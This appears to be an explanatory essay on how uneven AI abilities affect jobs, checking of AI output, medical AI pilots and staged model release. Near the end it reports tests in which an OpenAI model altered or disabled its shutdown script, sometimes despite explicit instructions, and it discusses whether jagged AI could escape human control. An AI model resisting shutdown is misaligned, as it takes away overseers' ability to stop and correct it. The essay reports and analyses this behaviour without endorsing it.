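The focus effect also delays full automation a little. In the two-task example, the worker who concentrates on one task does it at quality 2, which doubles the quality AI needs to match them. But a firm might accept worse work if it is much cheaper. Workers may also lose bargaining power before the AI is ready. Gans notes that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible threat.

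Jobs with few tasks have the least protection. About three million Americans drive trucks, and a long-haul driver's work is mostly driving. Imas thinks people should worry more about truckers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, whose work he divides into at least seven or eight tasks that depend on one another.

### Twelve work-years in two days

Ethan Mollick's best example of a bottleneck comes from medicine, where Cochrane reviews combine all the good studies of a medical question. According to One Useful Thing, researchers used GPT-4.1, with careful prompting and supporting software, to reproduce and update 12 of these reviews in two days. They estimated that the same work would take about 12 work-years by hand. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, extracted the data, ran the statistics, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open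 supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. Those limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a human expert still had to deal with them.

Mollick takes this as a case of jaggedness protecting people from replacement, but it probably wouldn't protect most of the people involved. If an expert spent two full weeks on the leftover problems in each review, the 12 reviews would take about half a work-year, so one person could do what took about 25 before. The others would keep their work only if somebody wanted 25 times as many reviews. That demand could exist, because many medical questions have no up-to-date review, but somebody would have to pay for them.

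The two limits were also easy to fix. Both concerned access, and agents can now use browsers and email. They were bottlenecks of the kind Mollick calls reverse salients, a term he borrows from Hughes. Engineers are drawn to such problems because so much depends on them. Mollick therefore expects AI to advance in lurches, and he advises people to watch the bottlenecks rather than the benchmarks.

Some bottlenecks don't depend on AI's ability, and these may last longer. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, each one still needs a trial with real patients, who take time to recruit and monitor. The US Food and Drug Administration also still requires people to review the application. Better AI would increase demand for people who run trials, at least until the rules or methods change.

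### An AI researcher's job, task by task

OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own researchers shows how uneven agents can be within one occupation. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that runs finished models. By broad category, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

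If success on each task were independent of the others, an agent would launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to run the finished model, all without help, about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25). Agents are therefore far from doing the job alone, but they could still save a researcher a lot of time by watching the training runs.

Agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. The effect could be large. If agents succeeded on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones in both months, raising the easy share of delegated tasks from 5% to 43% would lift the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

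Bias could also make the improvement look too small, because researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks as the year went on, according to OpenAI's September data, summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Naam adds that some of the tasks are ambiguous or impossible, so nobody would score 100%. Even after he adjusts for this, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. The agents have almost certainly improved, given how much their scores on fixed tests rose over the same months, but the doubling is a rough figure.

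So far, people still do most of the thinking about what to try. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his main idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

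OpenAI's spending fits the weak-link account. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. A company would be unlikely to spend that much on top of a salary unless it thought the researcher's direction made the agents' work worth having. But OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and has an interest in showing how much its staff use them.

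### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led by Princeton researchers, that tested whether agents could do the thinking as well. The trial used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

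The human reviewers rejected both papers, confidently scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed directions much like those of the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They also had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

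Six days is much less than the months the original authors spent, and no human team tried the same work in that time for comparison. But lack of time doesn't seem to explain the failure, because both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures.

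Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Several of the researchers also had a known position to defend, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this could have influenced the study. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them. The larger problem is that both models were several months behind the best ones by the end of November.

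If the result holds for newer models, judgment is the bottleneck in AI research and engineering no longer is. AI as Normal Technology uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to argue that even a hundredfold speedup of the parts AI can do would then speed up research only a little. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

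With s at 100, the overall speedup is about 2 when p is 50%, 9 when p is 90%, and 50 when p is 99%. Only the first is arguably small, so the conclusion depends on how much of research is judgment, which nobody has measured well.

### Forecasting jobs from lists of tasks

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from exposure scores. A widely cited 2023 paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes a person by at least half. Imas reports that the paper found about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% have at least half. A person may still be needed for half the time on every exposed task, so "80% exposed" doesn't mean that 80% of the job will disappear, though people often read it that way.

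Scores that add up a job's exposed tasks also leave out how the tasks depend on one another. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these scores overstate job losses when one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. The scores can understate losses for a job like truck driving, which has moderate exposure overall but one task that matters more than all the others.

The order of the tasks matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the steps AI carries out tend to come in unbroken chains, and that people use AI less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. Suppose two jobs have the same exposure score because AI can do five of the ten steps in each. In the first job, those five steps come one after another, so a worker hands over the work once and checks it once. In the second, they alternate with human steps, so the worker has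 to hand over and check the work five times, and may find it easier to do everything by hand.

Older forecasts have a discouraging record. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. Silicon Continent reports that a decade later, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.6 million of them and projected 5% growth by 2034. The bureau projected a 6% fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. These projections could also be wrong, but the difference makes sense because clerks mostly record and reconcile transactions, while accountants also interpret tax law for clients and sign audits for which they are legally responsible.

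Exposure scores are still useful for finding the jobs that AI will change. Forecasting employment also requires knowing which tasks are essential to the job, whether workers do those tasks better when they have more time for them, whether the firm can split them off from the rest of the job, and how much more customers would buy at a lower price.

### Tests on whole pieces of work

Some newer benchmarks use complete pieces of paid work instead of lists of tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three of them, including OpenAI's GDPval, which covers professional work done on a computer, and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole profession. In many jobs,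 the hard part is working out what the task should be, and in a benchmark like GDPval the model is given a task that is already defined.

The Remote Labor Index, the harder test, has 240 real projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as design, video and data analysis, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. People compare the AI's work with the professional's, because automatic graders can't yet handle such varied files. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

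The best score was 2.5% when the index came out. Eight months later, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Models released since then may well score higher.

A score of 16.1% leaves most of this work to people, but it may not stay low for long. If a typical project had ten parts that all had to be acceptable, a 2.5% automation rate would mean the AI got each part right about 69% of the time, and 16.1% would mean about 83%. At 90% per part, the automation rate would be 35%, and at 99% it would be 90%. If the AI improved steadily at each part, the automation rate would therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

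Models score much higher when they get credit for partly finished work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Work at that level may still need a person to finish it.

The Remote Labor Index can overstate or understate AI's effect on freelance jobs. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, a likely bottleneck in freelance work. It also counts only what AI does alone, and a freelancer might use the same model to finish the other 84% of projects much faster. If clients didn't order more work, fewer freelancers could then do all of it, even though AI had fully automated only a small part.

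### What employment figures can show

Travel agents went through something similar when online booking took over one part of their job many years ago. Their employment in the United States is more than 60% below its peak around 2000, according to Silicon Continent. The agents who stayed moved to complicated and expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The remaining human task became more valuable, as Gans and Goldfarb's model allows, but most of the jobs still disappeared. Part of the rise in earnings may reflect lower-paid agents leaving.

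Freelance markets should react early to current AI, because clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, reported that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This is some evidence that AI creates work as well as removing it. But both companies benefit from that conclusion, and the budgets of projects that clients still post are weak evidence about the projects they no longer need to post.

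Total employment in an occupation is harder to interpret because it also depends on interest rates, the business cycle and earlier overhiring, and because a firm that wants fewer people can wait for some to leave. Stable employment over a year or two therefore doesn't rule out that AI will soon be able to do the bottleneck task, and a fall in employment doesn't show that AI caused it. Comparing occupations with similar exposure to AI but different bottlenecks, such as accountants and accounting clerks, would be more informative than following either one alone.

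### Whether uneven AI helps workers and even AI replaces them

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that jaggedness could help predict what happens to jobs. They hypothesize that very jagged AI will tend to complement workers, because people keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. AI with more even abilities might have little effect until it becomes the better value, and then replace people rapidly and on a large scale.

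Medicine gives the hypothesis some support. Imas counts more than 870 radiology tools approved in the US and says they help radiologists rather than replace them. OpenAI's researchers also work with agents that have very uneven abilities, and they direct most of the agents' work.

Travel agents are evidence against the idea that one weak task keeps a person in the job. A booking website is as jagged as a pocket calculator, and it removed most of their jobs. A truck that can drive itself but can't hold a conversation would be just as jagged, and just as bad for drivers. The effect on jobs depends on whether the AI's weak spots fall on tasks that the job can't do without and that the firm can't easily hand to fewer people. An AI that is bad at reading clocks and one that is bad at calming angry clients could have the same jaggedness index, but only the second leaves much for a customer service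 agent to do.

Morris and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that particular combinations of strengths and weaknesses may lead to different kinds of replacement. Their prediction about evenly capable AI is untested because nobody has built it. The O-ring model and the freelance projects both suggest that very uneven AI could also replace people suddenly, in any job where developers fix its last essential weakness.

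### Keeping the job but not hiring beginners

An employer that automates a task can keep the job but stop hiring beginners for it. The bottleneck argument applies to people who can do the task AI is weak at, and beginners usually can't do it yet. They often start with document review, first drafts, routine code and reconciling accounts, which are the tasks AI is most likely to take over first.

Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automating part of a job affects pay and entry. When software takes over the easier part, such as an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work demands more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so wages can rise while employment falls, and beginners do badly. When software takes over the hardest part, more people qualify, so employment may rise and wages may fall, and beginners may do well.

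OpenAI's researchers show how this could happen even in an occupation that still depends on people. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In a separate survey, the median respondent said that keeping coding agents for three months was worth losing 40% of the team's headcount. The choices were hypothetical, and OpenAI has continued to hire, including for safety research. But if the model is more useful than an experienced engineer's help, a beginner's help is probably worth even less.

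Giving beginners' work to AI could hurt firms later. *Workflows and Automation* points out that doing one task often makes people better at related ones, and so predicts that workers will keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. A lawyer who has never reviewed documents, for example, may be worse at planning a case. A firm that gives all its document review to AI saves money now but may lack experienced lawyers in ten years. Training beginners anyway is also risky, because they may leave for a rival that didn't train its own.

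Amodei's warning was about entry-level white-collar jobs, where the bottleneck argument is weakest. Silicon Continent argues that he confuses automating tasks with eliminating jobs, but accepts that the disruption of junior careers is real. Total employment would show that disruption late, because experienced people can stay for decades after a firm stops hiring juniors to replace them.

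## Which decisions can be handed over, and with what checks

Someone with a task to hand over can use the AI's answer as it is, pay somebody to check it, or give the task to a person instead. The best choice depends on how often the AI is right, how much a right answer is worth, how much an uncaught error costs, how much a check costs, and how many errors the check catches.

### A rule for choosing

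Let p be the chance that the AI is right, V the value of a right answer, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. A check costs c and catches a share r of the errors. If a caught error is worth nothing, because the firm throws the answer away, the average value per task is

AI without a check = p × V − (1 − p) × L

AI with a check = p × V − (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L − c

Suppose a firm can give a task to a person or to an AI that is right 95% of the time. A right answer from the AI is worth 100, and an uncaught error costs 5,000. A check costs 20 and catches 90% of errors. Giving the task to a person is worth 40 on average, after wages and the person's own mistakes. Without a check, the AI earns an average of 95 per task from right answers and loses 250 from errors, for a net loss of 155. Checking every answer cuts the loss from errors to 25, which leaves a gain of 50 after the cost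 of the check. That is more than the 40 from using a person, so the firm should use the AI and check every answer.

But the 95% is an average, so the AI could be right 99.9% of the time on half of the tasks and 90.1% on the other half.

| | AI without a check | AI with a check | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (95% right) | −155 | 50 | 40 |
| Stronger half (99.9% right) | 95 | 79 | 40 |
| Weaker half (90.1% right) | −405 | 21 | 40 |

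A user who can tell which half of the tasks the AI does better leaves the AI unchecked on that half and gives the weaker half to people. The average value per task is then about 67, a gain of 17 without any improvement in the AI or the check. Checking everything wastes money on the stronger half, where there are almost no errors to catch, and lets too many errors through on the weaker half.

At these prices, the firm should use the AI without checking it if it is right more than about 99.6% of the time, and have a person do the task if the AI is right less than about 93.3% of the time. Between those rates, the firm should use the AI and check its work. Gans derives a similar three-way rule for extra reasoning, in which users do without the AI if it would still make too much error with the extra reasoning.

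The cost of an error matters as much as the AI's accuracy. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a check that costs 20 is worth paying for only if an uncaught error costs more than about 444. A mistake in a dinner recipe usually costs less than that, so most people needn't pay for a check. If an error costs more than 7,000, the person is a better choice than the AI, even with the check. A firm that doesn't know whether an error would cost 5,000 or 10,000 therefore can't tell which option is best, however well it has measured the AI. Comparing averages is also a mistake when one error could ruin the firm, because it may not survive long enough for the gains to make up for the loss.

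### What a check costs

Two working papers discussed by The Straits Times approach this problem from different sides. Gans's paper is about users who can't see where the AI is reliable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, is about the cost of finding out whether a finished piece of work is any good. It argues that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while checking depends on people's time and experience, so AI will produce more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Its formula is

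cost of checking = checker's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ checker's experience

A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experts can often check a decision sooner because they can foresee the result, but they also charge more. If an expert has four times a novice's experience but charges five times as much, the expert's check is faster but still more expensive.

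The formula is better for ranking tasks than for estimating their costs. Catalini and colleagues count all the time before an error surfaces as a cost, because somebody is responsible for the error until then, but a check can be much quicker. A clerk can find a wrong citation in a minute, even though it may not cause trouble for months. The paper is also purely theoretical and does not measure how fast either cost is changing.

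People can sometimes check an AI's answer without understanding how the AI reached it. A mathematician can verify each line of a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. Thalidomide is at the other extreme. The paper mentions it as a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. The Straits Times gives the example of a building that will collapse in the first storm even though the engineering calculations look fine.

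*Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a task as safe to automate only if the AI is cheaper than a person and the check costs less than the user is willing to pay for safety. In the worked example, a check prevents an average loss of 225 per task (5% × 90% × 5,000), so the firm should be willing to pay up to 225 for it. On the stronger half, the check prevents an average loss of only 4.5, so it isn't worth paying 20 for it there.

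A firm may skip a worthwhile check if other people bear the loss. Suppose the firm would pay only 250 of the 5,000 and its customers would bear the rest. The firm then gains 82.5 per task without the check and about 74 with it, so it skips the check and saves the 20 it costs, even though the firm and its customers together lose 155 per task without it. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want the law to make firms liable for the harm. If this firm had to pay the full 5,000, it would be better off checking.

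### Using AI to check AI

A second AI model is a cheap checker, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Suppose the firm replaces its human check with an AI check that costs 1 and that it believes also catches 90% of errors. It expects to gain 69 per task. But if the two models share so many blind spots that the check catches only half of the errors, the firm loses 31 per task. Its records will still look excellent, because nearly every answer will have passed the check.

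Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence and model it as a penalty for correlated errors, but they don't measure the penalty. AI reviewers can still help, since those in the Princeton-led research trial raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. A firm can measure a checker's catch rate by planting known errors in a batch of work. These should be the convincing kind of error that the AI actually makes. The firm should test human checkers the same way, because their attention may lapse once they come to trust the AI. In the worked example, a person is the better choice if the check catches less than 86% of errors.

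When some work can't be checked, the paper proposes limiting how much of it the AI does:

most the AI may do = tolerable amount of bad work ÷ (share nobody can check × share of that work that goes wrong)

If nobody can check 40% of the AI's work and 10% of that part is wrong, then 4% of all its work is wrong and nobody notices. A firm that can tolerate 20 such cases a month should give the AI no more than 500 tasks a month. But the firm has to guess the 10% error rate, because nobody can check the work it applies to.

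### A legal brief with invented cases

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief for a man who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. ChatGPT invented several court decisions, with quotations and citations, and the brief relied on them. According to the federal court's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz hadn't thought ChatGPT could make up cases. When he asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. He and a colleague stood by the cases even after the court questioned whether they existed, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

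ChatGPT could write a fluent legal argument, but Schwartz also trusted it with the related task of finding real precedents, for which it had no database of cases to search. Anyone with access to a legal database could have looked up the case names in a few minutes. He chose the easier check of asking ChatGPT, which missed the error because the same system had made it.

### A limited role in breast screening

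The best-tested case of handing part of a medical decision to AI is probably breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the main decision the AI made alone was how much checking each one received.

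The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it didn't raise the rate by 20% or more. The 95% interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI narrowly passed. The trial shows that AI with fewer human readings is not much worse on this measure, and it may be better.

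Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. The radiologists did less reading without missing more cancers or raising more false alarms.

The published rates imply that screening found roughly 80 more cancers with AI (about 340 versus 260), but interval cancers fell by only about 11 (from about 93 to 82). So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within the two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped those women, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm. Harmless cancers are less of a worry here because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not the earliest, non-invasive kind.

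The trial is a good model for assigning AI a role, but it is hard to copy. Gommers and colleagues enrolled the last women in December 2022 and published this result just over three years later, partly because interval cancers take time to appear. A developer can replace a language model several times in that period. The result applies to one image-reading system in one screening programme. A hospital wanting to use a different system, or to remove the remaining radiologist, would need new evidence.

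### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a larger handover with less evidence but much lower stakes. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in a medical history, and the AI scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how oversight loosens:

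- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 400, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards, in a weekly batch.
- After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The AI in Utah's acne pilot can choose from only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The company must report any harm to the state within 24 hours. Cases that fall outside the criteria or raise concerns go to a human doctor, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

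These limits do more for safety than the reviews do. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, and after 500 without an error it could still be 0.6%. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500. Reviewing 500 prescriptions would be far too weak a test for a dangerous drug, but the likely side effects here are redness, dryness and peeling, so the state can reasonably learn from a few hundred patients. The drug list doesn't protect against every harmful mistake, though, because the AI could treat a more serious skin disease as acne.

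Nolla's evidence is hard to interpret. Its chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company reports that its AI agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time. The disagreements could be harmless choices between two similar creams, or they could include the serious mistakes. Agreement can also hide errors if a doctor approves whatever the AI suggests. The test would be more informative if the doctor chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice and then rated how much harm each disagreement could do.

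In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before Legion moves to monthly samples. The first test allows up to four disagreements. An AI that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time would pass it about one time in eight, but would have almost no chance of passing the second. The AI must also hand over to a person immediately if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, or if the patient asks. The state doesn't waive liability if a patient comes to harm, so the company has a reason to pay for checks.

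An earlier Utah pilot shows why the harm a mistake could do matters more than how hard the decision looks. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, including some for asthma and high blood pressure. Renewing a prescription sounds easier than writing one, since a clinician has already chosen the drug. But a mistake with blood-pressure medicine can do far more damage than a mistake with acne cream. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs.

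Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine on its own. He told the Los Angeles Times that such systems should meet the same high standards as people, and he doesn't think they can. A fair comparison would also count people who now go without treatment, because a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300 and the app costs about $5 a month.

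### Testing a system before relying on it

A firm should test an AI on its own tasks, with the instructions, files and software its staff will use. Morris and colleagues point out that tools and interfaces can substantially change what a model does well, so a score for the model alone may not apply to the product a firm buys. Past work is a good source of tasks, as long as the firm now knows the right answers and the AI can't find them in the files.

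The rule shows how much testing each kind of handover needs. In the worked example, the AI needs no check if its error rate is below about 0.44%. To be 95% confident of that, the firm would have to see about 670 right answers in a row. Using the AI with a check is justified if the error rate is below 6.7%, and the firm could show that with the same confidence after only 44 right answers in a row. Many firms could run the shorter test in a week but would struggle to run the longer one at all, so checked AI is the sensible starting point for most work with serious stakes.

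Running each task several times distinguishes two kinds of unreliability. Suppose one AI gets each of ten tasks right in nine runs out of ten, and another gets nine tasks right every time and the tenth wrong every time. Both score 90%. Comparing several answers to the same question will expose most of the first AI's errors. It won't expose the second's, because its wrong answers all agree, but a firm can give that one task to a person.

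The average can also hide a weak group of tasks. In a test of 100 tasks from the worked example, the firm should expect about five errors, nearly all from the weaker half. It will notice this only if it sorts the tasks by type, which it should do before looking at the results, because any five errors will have something in common by chance. The Swedish researchers looked at groups of women in this way. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, screening caught 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it. AI helped this group more than the average woman, but screening still missed a larger share of their cancers than average.

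Gans adds two precautions. The first is to count a type of task as safe only if its estimated error plus a margin for uncertainty is within what the user can tolerate. Suppose a firm can tolerate errors in 5% of cases, and its tests find 6 errors in 300 invoices and 1 error in 50 contracts. Both rates are 2%, but the firm might approve only the invoices, because the true rate for contracts could be as high as 9%. The second is to record how many tasks the AI declines, because a system can look very accurate by refusing the hard ones. That may be fine for the user, but somebody still has to do those tasks.

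The firm should rerun the tests after every model change and after large changes to the instructions or tools. If it can choose when to switch, it should keep the old version running until the new one passes. The firm should use the tests to look for new strengths as well as new failures.

Spot checks during use can catch unannounced changes, but their reliability depends on how many cases are checked, not on the percentage. Suppose an update to a system like Nolla's raises its error rate to 2%. If the system handles 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains 100 of them and has an 87% chance of including at least one error. If it handles 100 a month, the same percentage gives a sample of 10 and an 18% chance. A small programme should therefore check a much larger share, or go back to reviewing every case for a while after each update.

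### Dangerous skills that arrive early

Developers also have to decide whether to release a model, and its strongest skills can matter more to that decision than its weakest. Morris and colleagues argue that a model could become dangerously good at one thing well before it matches people's general ability, so anyone who tracks only general ability could be taken by surprise. Their example, from January 2026, is a sudden jump in AI's ability to find software flaws, which could put banks and power grids at risk before anyone improved their defences.

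Something close to this happened three months later, in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice, so the jump was uneven even within hacking.

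Mythos only partly supports the argument, because it was also very good at long software tasks in general, and its hacking ability may have come largely from better programming. Even so, seven months is a long time for defenders to be wrong about what attackers can do, so developers have good reason to test dangerous skills directly, whatever a model's overall score.

The restricted release was somewhat like the first stage of Utah's pilot, with few users and close oversight while people learned what could go wrong. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Counting errors is a weaker way to justify staged release here than it is for acne cream, because a single successful attack could do enormous damage and the developer might never hear about it.

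### Whether gaps make AI safer

Morris and colleagues point out that a very jagged AI may lack the range of skills to carry out a complicated plan alone, and would need people to do the parts it can't. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical skill. They suggest that a jagged system may be less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities, and that improvement in a model's weakest skills is itself a warning sign.

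This is a good argument about an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, but a poor one about misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write an attack can choose the target, notice when the plan isn't working and do whatever the model does badly. The criminal can also fill gaps with other models that have different weaknesses. And a weakness offers protection only until developers fix it, which they are usually trying to do.

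Some harmful acts also require only a narrow range of abilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites tests in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, altered or disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The researchers who ran the tests attribute this mainly to training that rewards finishing the task, and don't think the model was trying to survive. An agent that is good at removing obstacles but bad at judging which ones to leave alone could do a lot of damage by accident, especially if it has access to important systems.

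Gaps in an AI's abilities therefore probably lower the risk that it carries out a long plan of its own, while leaving the risk of misuse mostly unchanged and making some accidents more likely. A developer who wants to rely on a weakness as a safeguard should test whether the weakness remains when a skilled person works with the model and the model can call on other models, since an attacker could arrange both.
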